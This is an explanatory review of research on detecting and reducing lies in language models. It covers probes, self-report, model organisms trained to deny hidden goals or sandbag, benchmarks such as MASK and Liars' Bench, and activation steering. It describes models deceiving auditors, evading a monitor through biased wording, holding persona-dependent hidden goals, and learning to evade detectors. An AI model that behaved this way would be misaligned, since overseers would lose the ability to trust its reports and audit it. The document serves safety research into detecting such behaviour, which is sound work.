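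Lies are presumably rare in ordinary use, so most of the detector's alarms would probably be false even at the original detection rate of 96 percent. Suppose a model makes 10,000 statements and 10 of them are lies. At the corrected rate, the detector catches about 7 of the lies, but it also flags 1 percent of the 9,990 honest statements, or about 100. Only about 7 percent of the alarms are then real. At the original rate, the share would still be below 9 percent, so the false-alarm rate matters far more here than the correction. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.07 percent of honest statements while still catching 7 lies in 10.

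Such a detector can still be useful, because someone with time to review the 107 flagged statements would find most of the lies without reading the other 9,893. But a single alarm is weak evidence that the model lied.

### Whether the test models were lying

A detection rate also depends on which responses the researchers labelled as lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples anyone can label with confidence. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal.

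They compare models with animals and people that mislead others in different ways. A stick insect misleads predators simply through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. The dog's behaviour would look more like the poker player's if it stopped whining whenever its owner was plainly sceptical. A model that has learned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice is probably like the ordinary dog, because it responds to a cue and nothing suggests that it is trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

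Harder cases arise when training rewards concealment. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications while being rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording with no representation of why. A lie detector should perhaps fire in the first case, but we can't tell which case it is from the summaries alone.

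Prompts that induce lying are also ambiguous. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but surrounded the denial with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was likely to write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. As in the role-play experiments, the model may not be trying to make anybody believe a false sentence it writes in a story.

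A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was sincere, and a lie detector would be correct not to flag it.

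Cooney and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception. They count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the same context. This definition still depends on what the model believes. In their example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Training might instead have changed its belief or taught it to make the claim by reflex.

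They applied this standard to seven families of model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They found only limited evidence of the hidden belief in most families, because the builders had checked little more than whether the intended behaviour appeared. One common type performs badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password, and it may simply have learned two ways of answering. The builders of one such set wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). The strongest earlier case was a set of models trained to assume that the user was a woman or a man and to deny knowing it. Even in that set, the model trained to assume the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23 percent of the time on new tasks.

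Many earlier model organisms also started from Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. In three sets of yes-or-no questions, the ordinary version of this model claimed to have hidden goals and similar behaviours on 17 to 27 percent of questions, though nobody had trained it to have them. If a model is often wrong about its own goals, we learn little about lie detectors by testing them on its denials.

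These doubts affect the best-known comparison of detectors, *Liars' Bench*, published by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025. It covers both prompted and trained lying. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and a detector that uses follow-up questions both did little better than chance in many of its settings. In one setting, the user asks a dangerous technical question and announces a plan to build a bioweapon. The benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for these questions, and it disagreed with the key for 34 percent of the responses labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. Smith and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter in this setting and then said that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which suggests that it was not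 trying to deceive the user. A perfect detector would score badly on labels like these, so the poor results on *Liars' Bench* may be partly due to the benchmark.

Better labels require proof that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and getting that proof is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed. A model that concealed a belief in every context would never enter the test set, although people would most want to catch that kind of model. So the test sets are probably easier than the real problem, but nobody can directly measure how much easier.

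### The AI Security Institute's study

Cooney and colleagues designed their June 2026 study with this limit in mind. They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it detects something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about belief, such as a 95 percent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Most earlier work implicitly aimed at the strong hope, and this study tested detectors against that standard.

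They trained 13 model organisms, each combining one of seven hidden behaviours with one of two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The fourteenth combination did not lie consistently enough to use. One organism assumes the user is a woman and adapts its answers, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but answers them normally in other languages. Others invent citations about AI safety or quietly promote themselves over rival models.

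All of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To make an organism, Cooney and colleagues described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, and had another model make small edits. They kept only the responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, then trained the model on them without the system prompt. One organism, for example, writes in its chain of thought that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then denies it in its answer.

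The reasoning was part of the training data, so it too could be a script. To test this, Cooney and colleagues gave some of the organisms new tasks that drew on the belief indirectly. One task was translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60 percent of such cases with the older Qwen version and 78 percent with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new problems. Many of these tasks have acceptable answers that don't require the belief, so even an organism with a firm belief would not use it every time.

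The study compared four detectors:

- The Goldowsky-Dill probe averages its scores over the tokens of the response.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new, asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Its training examples include models that lie and then confess, and models that lie and then deny it. An honest "no" and a lying "no" therefore both appear, and the probe has to tell them apart by something other than the word.
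- A classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the response and looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of answering yes or no. It does not use activations.
- A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation together with the model's reasoning, but without the system prompt, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.

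Cooney and colleagues first tried the detectors on prompted lies. They selected trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, which gave about 5,000 responses. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, because more capable models might have been harder to read.

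The detectors did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest responses, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
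| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 corresponds to catching about 5 percent of lies. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four. The two results are compatible because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary assistant responses, and it was evidently wrong for questions about hidden goals. Part of the drop in accuracy is therefore a calibration failure, but an auditor would have trouble finding a better threshold without labelled lies from the model under investigation.

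To find out what caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues put the original gender instructions in the system prompt of a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions were at or near chance here too, so they apparently don't work on this style of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents a lie. It may also have made the denial partly habitual, so that the model represents it less clearly as a lie. In that case, some of the labels would be wrong despite the checks.

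The judge reached 0.82 on the trained organisms and was the only detector that still performed well. It had an unfair advantage, since Cooney and colleagues had selected the organisms for stating their beliefs in the reasoning that the judge reads. It would help little with a model that lied without writing anything revealing. The study was also limited because the two Qwen versions are closely related, and because training on a model's own prompted responses may not resemble the way a deployed model would come to lie. None of the organisms had been trained against the detectors. Such training can teach a model to evade a detector instead of becoming honest, as Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported in 2025. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

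Detectors that don't read activations have also generalized poorly to new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another kind, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. This suggests that the detectors had learned what each setting looks like. Label quality was again a problem, as about a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them.

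### More training data and larger probes

In October 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI published much better results for probes, partly on the same organisms. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used far more varied training data and probes that read several layers and many tokens together.

They too aim at knowing falsehoods, and their definition spells out what counts as evidence of belief. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts some statement $s$ that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the response. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

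- The conversation clearly establishes it, for instance through the result of a search that the model ran.
- The model says it reliably once the researchers remove whatever pressure made it say the opposite.
- The model did well on training data that it could have learned only by taking the statement to be true.

The definition concerns only belief, so a statement that happens to be true can still be a knowing falsehood.

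Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual if the conversation itself establishes what the model believes, and introspective otherwise. Anyone who reads the transcript can label a contextual falsehood, and the label applies to any competent model. A model's lie denying a hidden goal is introspective, because the same words would be honest from a model without that goal. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, so the researchers trained probes on those and tested whether the probes also worked on introspective ones.

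Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most transcripts consist of an existing exchange followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no answer. That final answer can be false after an honest first answer or honest after a lie, so a probe can't do well just by classifying the first answer. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the researchers estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong. Nearly all the text came from models other than the ones they probed, and few transcripts include any reasoning.

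The probe that builds in the fewest assumptions about how a model represents concepts, which they call axial, is itself a small transformer. It takes activations from six layers for every token in the last user message and the last response, and combines them first across tokens and then across layers. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for six linear probes. To score a response, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.":

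$$c = f(\text{conversation}, \text{"Yes."}) - f(\text{conversation}, \text{"No."})$$

If the response was a lie, "Yes." is a second falsehood and should score higher than "No." Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the Institute's organisms and one of their own. They asked each organism whether it had its actual hidden goal, which it falsely denied, and whether it had the other organisms' goals, which it honestly denied. They removed the reasoning before scoring. As a self-report baseline, they asked the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted its log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". This baseline needs no probe or training data.

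| Organism's hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
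| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |

On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997, which is strong for falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text. But the self-report baseline did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. The baseline can work even when the model always answers "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful. If the model gives "No" a probability of 3 percent after a lie and 1 percent after an honest answer, the baseline still ranks the two correctly. So most of what the probe found on these organisms was already available in the model's output probabilities. A probe would have a clearer advantage on a model whose output probabilities did not differ between lies and honest answers, but these organisms do not test that case.

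Probe size mattered little here either, as the six linear probes had a median of 0.90. All the methods look weaker at a fixed threshold. At a 2 percent false alarm rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40 percent of lies and self-report caught 39 percent. If 10 of 10,000 statements were lies, either method would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 200 other statements.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe, using honest answers to ordinary control questions as the negative cases. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with the 0.75 reported by Cooney and colleagues. Single-layer linear probes with the new training data reached 0.74 to 0.86, so reading several layers and tokens together seems to account for about half or more of the improvement. But the two groups used different questions, and in this comparison the axial probe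 read transcripts that included the reasoning, where the organism states its goal. The 0.908 in the main test is a better guide to how well the probe detects lies that are not evident from the text.

The probes had a clearer advantage over self-report on politically sensitive questions, where Chinese open-weight models sometimes repeat the government's position and sometimes answer accurately. On five of six models, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen models. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the answers that a judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81 to 92 percent of each model's answers. The judge rated whether the answers were false, not whether the model believed them to be false.

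Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the probes to monitor software agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. On one benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that used only the agent's actions, and the probe needed far less compute.

The probe failed mainly on the maths organism, and the reason is open to dispute. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe is right and that the organism does not quite believe it has the goal when it denies having it. They note that in its reasoning it tends to say that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms state what they know. A separate model trained to answer questions about activations also did worst on this organism. When the earlier conversation included an example of the organism deliberately failing a maths problem, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to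 0.93.

This explanation may be correct, but it uses the detector's failure as evidence about the belief the detector was supposed to test. Adding an example of a wrong solution to the conversation also changes the task. The transcript then contains some evidence of the behaviour, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on.

### Denials that depend on the persona

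Hollinsworth and colleagues built the eighth organism so that the same denial would be a lie in one setting and honest in another. A line in its system prompt states whether the user is an enterprise customer or on the free tier. With enterprise customers, the organism steers questions about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies having any such goal. Its training kept its behaviour with free users close to the original model's. In tests, it recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions from enterprise customers and none of 159 from free users.

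The probe flagged 94 percent of the enterprise denials at a 2 percent false-alarm rate. With the free-tier line in the prompt, it flagged only 2 percent of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the two lines activate different personas, and that the free-tier persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. The difference in flagging rates is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the wording of a denial. But if the free-tier denials were as honest as the ones about other goals, the free-tier AUROC should have been about 0.5, and it was 0.745. Some of the score may therefore come from the topic of the question, or from traces of the goal remaining in the free-tier persona.

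The free-tier answer is still misleading for an auditor, because the same network produces both personas and will promote Bird Labs when an enterprise customer asks about chips. If a harmful goal were active only under certain conditions, an auditor who questioned the model under other conditions could get a denial and a low probe score. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this a bottleneck for using probes to audit models before release, because the auditor would first have to find the persona that has the goal.

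## Steering a model towards honesty

Steering is meant to make a model answer honestly by changing the activations that produce its output, whereas a probe can only flag a suspicious answer. In a simple demonstration, Zou and colleagues asked a chat model about the highest mountain in the world. It normally told the truth, but it lied when they subtracted the honesty reading vector from its activations. When they told it to lie, adding the vector made it tell the truth.

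### Changing activations during a run

Adding a vector does not change the model's weights. While the model runs, software replaces the activation $h$ that a chosen layer produces with a new vector $h'$, and the later layers continue from $h'$. The software does this for every token the model writes and, in some set-ups, for every token of the prompt.

Zou and colleagues use three operations to compute the replacement from a vector $v$:

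$$h' = h \pm v, \qquad h' = h + \text{sign}(h \cdot v)\, v, \qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

We can compare these operations by applying each to the activation $(-1, 5, 0.5)$, supposing that the earlier direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ represents honesty. This activation scores −0.2, which is slightly towards dishonesty if zero is neutral.

| Operation | New activation | New score |
|---|---|---|
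| Add the vector | (−0.4, 5, 1.3) | 0.8 |
| Add it with the sign of the current reading | (−1.6, 5, −0.3) | −1.2 |
| Project it out | (−0.88, 5, 0.66) | 0 |

Only plain addition makes this activation score as honest. The second operation amplifies whatever is already there, so it pushes a dishonest activation further towards dishonesty. Projection, the removal step from the tests of belief, gives every activation a score of zero, so it can't push the model towards honesty. Honesty steering therefore usually uses addition, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the strength.

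### Reading vectors, contrast vectors and LoRRA

Zou and colleagues compared three sources for the change, which they call controllers. The simplest is the reading vector from LAT. After extraction, it takes almost no computation to use, but it shifts every activation in the same direction regardless of the input.

A contrast vector depends on the input. The model processes the same text twice, once with a prompt that asks for a truthful answer and once with a prompt that asks for an untruthful one. The difference between the two activations at layer $\ell$ is the contrast vector:

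$$v^c_\ell = h_\ell(x^+) - h_\ell(x^-)$$

When several layers are steered at once, a change at layer 10, for example, carries through to layer 11, so a contrast vector computed for layer 11 beforehand no longer fits. Zou and colleagues therefore change the earliest layer first, compute the contrast for the next one with that change in place, and continue upwards. This method needs more than three times the usual computation for every input.

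Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves this cost into training. It attaches adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weights, to the model's attention steps. An adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. For each training text $x$, LoRRA computes a target from the original model,

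$$r_\ell = h_\ell(x) + \alpha v^c_\ell + \beta v_\ell$$

where $v_\ell$ is an optional reading vector. It then trains the adapters to minimise the distance between $r_\ell$ and the activation that the adapted model computes for the same text without either prompt. Only tokens in the response count towards the loss. The adapted model learns to behave internally as if someone had added the contrast vector, and because the adapters can be merged into the weights, running it costs almost nothing extra.

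They tested all three on TruthfulQA with standard scoring. The reading vector and the adapters came from a general set of instructions and responses, while the contrast vector came from each test question as the model processed it under the two prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent for two Llama 2 chat models from 2023.

| Controller | Extra cost for each input | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
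|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | Negligible | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | More than three times the computation | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | Negligible after training | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The contrast vector raised the larger model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, while a plain instruction to be truthful did not raise it. But the same model had reached 50.3 percent when simply asked to rate the truthfulness of each answer. The contrast vector beat that score by less than four points, and the other two controllers fell below it. The smaller model gained much more over its own rating score, which was only 32.2 percent.

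The contrast vector is also closely tied to prompting, because it is the difference between the activations that two instructions produce. Adding it therefore amplifies an instruction the model can already follow. If the model represents "truthful" as "what a well-informed person would say", adding the vector will strengthen that interpretation too.

### Inference-Time Intervention and Contrastive Activation Addition

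In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues developed Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) to make models answer more truthfully by steering attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention step. They train a separate probe on each head, using answers labelled true or false, and steer only the heads whose probes are most accurate. They add a vector to the activations of each chosen head. The vector points from false answers to true ones and is scaled by how much the head's activations normally vary in that direction.

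Nina Rimsky and colleagues' Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) acts on the whole residual stream, usually at one layer. The two prompts in each contrast pair share a multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the final token, and CAA adds it at every position after the user's prompt. Rimsky and colleagues used it to steer behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

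ITI steers the attention heads with the highest reading accuracy, while CAA steers at a layer chosen by testing where steering works. ITI's rule avoids generating and grading text for every head, but the heads that can be read most accurately may not be the best ones to steer.

Later work combines probing with steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a probe at every layer and steers at the layer where the probe has the highest AUROC. It adds the steering vector to the residual stream, as CAA does, and constructs the vector separately from the probe.

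### Choosing the strength

A steering coefficient can only be interpreted if we know the length of the vector it multiplies. Suppose honest and dishonest activations differ by 4 along a direction. A coefficient of 1 covers a quarter of that gap if the vector has length 1, and all of it if the vector is a difference of means with length 4. A coefficient of 2 in one study may therefore be a weaker intervention than a coefficient of 0.75 in another.

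Researchers usually choose the steering strength by trying several layers and coefficients, grading the resulting text, and keeping the best combination. Their criterion depends on their purpose. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that hide a trained behaviour, uses an honesty vector at layer 40 with a scale of 0.75, chosen because it drew the most effective confessions on a separate tuning set. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses another language model to grade each response for honesty and coherence. It then picks the setting that produces the most honest responses while keeping at least 90 percent of the coherence the model has under a well-behaved prompt. Without such a limit, the search could favour a strength that damages the text.

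The same paper introduces two methods that adjust the push to each token. Both start from the token's score $\rho$ along an honesty direction $\hat v$ of length one, and change the activation only if $\rho$ is below a threshold $m$ that separates honest from dishonest training responses. The first moves the score to a fixed target $s$, and the second reflects it across the threshold:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v, \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

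The table applies them to three tokens with a threshold of 1, a target of 2 and $\alpha = 1$, alongside a method that adds 2 to every score.

| Score before steering | Fixed addition | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fixed addition pushes the third token as hard as the first, although the third was already on the honest side. Reflection gives a token just below the threshold only a small push. In experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, fixed addition could make the model about as honest as the adaptive methods did, but small changes in the layer or the coefficient sharply reduced its performance. The adaptive methods worked over a wider range of settings.

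### Why effects can appear abruptly

A theory of steering helps explain why a small change in strength can matter so much. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues treat a model as holding odds between two concepts, such as one persona and its absence. The prompt supplies evidence for one or the other, and steering shifts the odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. If $p$ is the probability of the behaviour that goes with the concept, and $m$ is now the steering strength, then

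$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + e(x) + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $e(x)$ is the evidence in the prompt $x$, and $a$ measures how strongly the vector acts. The log odds rise linearly with steering strength, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

Suppose that under some pressure to lie, $b + e(x) = -4$, and that each unit of strength adds 2.

| Strength | Log-odds of an honest answer | Probability of an honest answer |
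|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

The first unit of steering strength adds only 10 percentage points to the probability of an honest answer, while the second and third add 38 each. The change looks even more sudden if the model always outputs its most probable answer, because the text then stays dishonest until that probability passes 50 percent. A researcher who stops at strength 1 could conclude that the vector does nothing.

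The formula also implies that no single strength suits all prompts. If a second prompt applies more pressure and starts at −8, a strength of 3 brings the probability of an honest answer to only 12 percent, compared with 88 percent for the first prompt. A strength tuned on prompts that apply mild pressure may therefore fail under heavy pressure.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their account mainly on personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with CAA and varied the number of in-character examples in the prompt. In their formula, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour at held-out steering strengths. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed before the model adopted the persona.

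Bigelow and colleagues did not test honesty, so applying their formula to lying is an extrapolation. The formula also holds only within a range of steering strengths, because very strong steering pushes activations outside the region where the model normally operates. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. A rise in the odds of acting out a persona does not mean that the model's beliefs about any fact have changed, even though Bigelow and colleagues call $p$ a "belief" in a concept.

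### Honesty when the model is under pressure

A higher TruthfulQA score can't establish that steering made a model more honest, because the model might only have become less likely to repeat popular misconceptions. The MASK benchmark is more suitable because it compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

Ren and colleagues applied LoRRA to two Llama 2 models and measured how much less often the models lied. For comparison, they added a sentence before the system prompt to ask the model to be honest and truthful.

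| Model size (parameters) | Gain from LoRRA | Gain from the honesty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 6.6 points | 12.2 points |
| 13 billion | 13.1 points | 8.8 points |

LoRRA did better than the prompt on the larger model but worse on the smaller one, and both models still lied in some cases. With two models from one family, we can't tell whether size explains the difference.

The score in this experiment is one minus the share of lies, and MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model can improve its score without saying what it believes. Suppose a model lies in 50 of 100 cases, answers honestly in 30 and evades in 20, for a score of 50%. If steering turns 20 of the lies into evasions, the score rises to 70%, but the model still states its belief in only 30 cases. This helps with reducing disinformation, but much less with finding out what the model knows.

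Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, studied how to distribute steering over a model's layers. They add a honesty direction at every layer, with a strength that peaks in the middle of the network and falls off on both sides:

$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In a 32-layer model with $\mu = 16$ and $\sigma = 4$, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. They compared this schedule with steering at the single best layer on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives MASK honesty scores for four of them.

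| Model | No steering | Single layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.8 | – | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering a single layer made both of these Qwen models less honest, and spreading the steering across layers reversed this. On Mistral, single-layer steering worked better. With the total strength held fixed on two models, the bell-shaped schedule beat both an equal split across all layers and a random allocation, so how the strength was distributed mattered as well as the total. The schedule also beat LoRRA on both models.

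Góral and colleagues tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores for the whole benchmark, which probably makes the steered scores a little too high. Their description of the vector also leaves out LAT's reversal of every other difference before PCA. If they skipped this step, that might be one reason single-layer steering sometimes backfired.

The largest gains come from the adaptive methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that Llama 3.3's MASK score rose from 53.6 percent to 81.2 percent with steering to a fixed target, and to 75.5 percent with reflection. The vector came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully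 or to deflect. An answer that left out the mistake counted as dishonest, so this training data is stricter about evasion than MASK is.

The same vector also worked on a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning lowered the MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent, and steering to a fixed target raised it to 79.4 percent. People could therefore extract an honesty vector from a model they trust and use it on later versions they trust less, at least if later training has not changed the direction that represents honesty.

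Another test used a version of the game Among Us, where two hidden impostors try to deceive the rest of the crew. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crew's share of wins rose from 49 to 95 percent with a fixed target and to 80 percent with reflection. Wins measure honesty only indirectly, because a steered impostor could also lose by playing badly. Steering to a fixed target reduced the Llama model's general ability, while reflection preserved it better, so differences in honesty may not explain the whole gap between 95 and 80 percent.

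### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

These gains are measured against an unsteered model, but changing the prompt or training the model could also make its answers more honest. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* compared such methods on a varied set of 32 dishonest models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the tests raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65 percent. Honesty steering vectors did worse than these simpler methods.

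The paper on adaptive steering responds to this result by attributing much of the gap to the data used to find the vector and to the choice of layer. It compares its own 60 percent reduction in dishonesty on MASK with 15 percent in the Anthropic study. This is a persuasive defence of steering in general, since the Góral results also show how much the effect depends on where steering is applied. But the comparison is between two steering results, so researchers would still have to test the better vector and honesty fine-tuning on the same models and questions to show that the vector works better.

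Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using models that nobody had trained to be dishonest for research. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on topics that the models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer these questions correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers computed the steering vector as a difference of means between prompts that ask for accurate information and prompts that ask for inaccurate information, and tuned its layer and strength on ten other questions.

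The three most reliable methods were putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, and having the model continue a plain document instead of replying as an assistant. Steering was less reliable. In the smaller model, ten responses to each question revealed an average of 26 percent of the relevant facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73 percent after it. None of the fine-tuning data concerned the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model.

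Some of these methods may work without making the model more honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the prompt with random chat exchanges also helped considerably, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset, and they suggest that such methods impair the model's ability to hide information. This could explain why an honesty vector had less effect. The vector captures the difference between being told to inform and being told to misinform, and a model that has learned to recite an official answer on certain topics may not represent this as misinforming anyone.

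## Steering other behaviours and beliefs about the situation

Zou and colleagues tried to steer several traits besides honesty, including the pursuit of power. They tested this with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that scores a player's choices for power and immorality as well as for reward. They trained LoRRA adapters, the small weight changes they had used for honesty, to push two Llama 2 chat models towards or away from both power-seeking and immoral behaviour. The table gives average scores over 30 games.

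| Model size (parameters) | Steering | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Towards | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7 billion | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7 billion | Away | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13 billion | Towards | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13 billion | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13 billion | Away | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering the larger model away from these tendencies lowered its power score by about 5 percent and its immorality score by about 4 percent, without reducing its reward. Steering it towards them had almost no effect, although the same steering raised the smaller model's immorality score by nearly 10 percent. The effects are modest, but the adapters were trained on general instructions, not games, so the change to activations carried over to choices in an unfamiliar setting.

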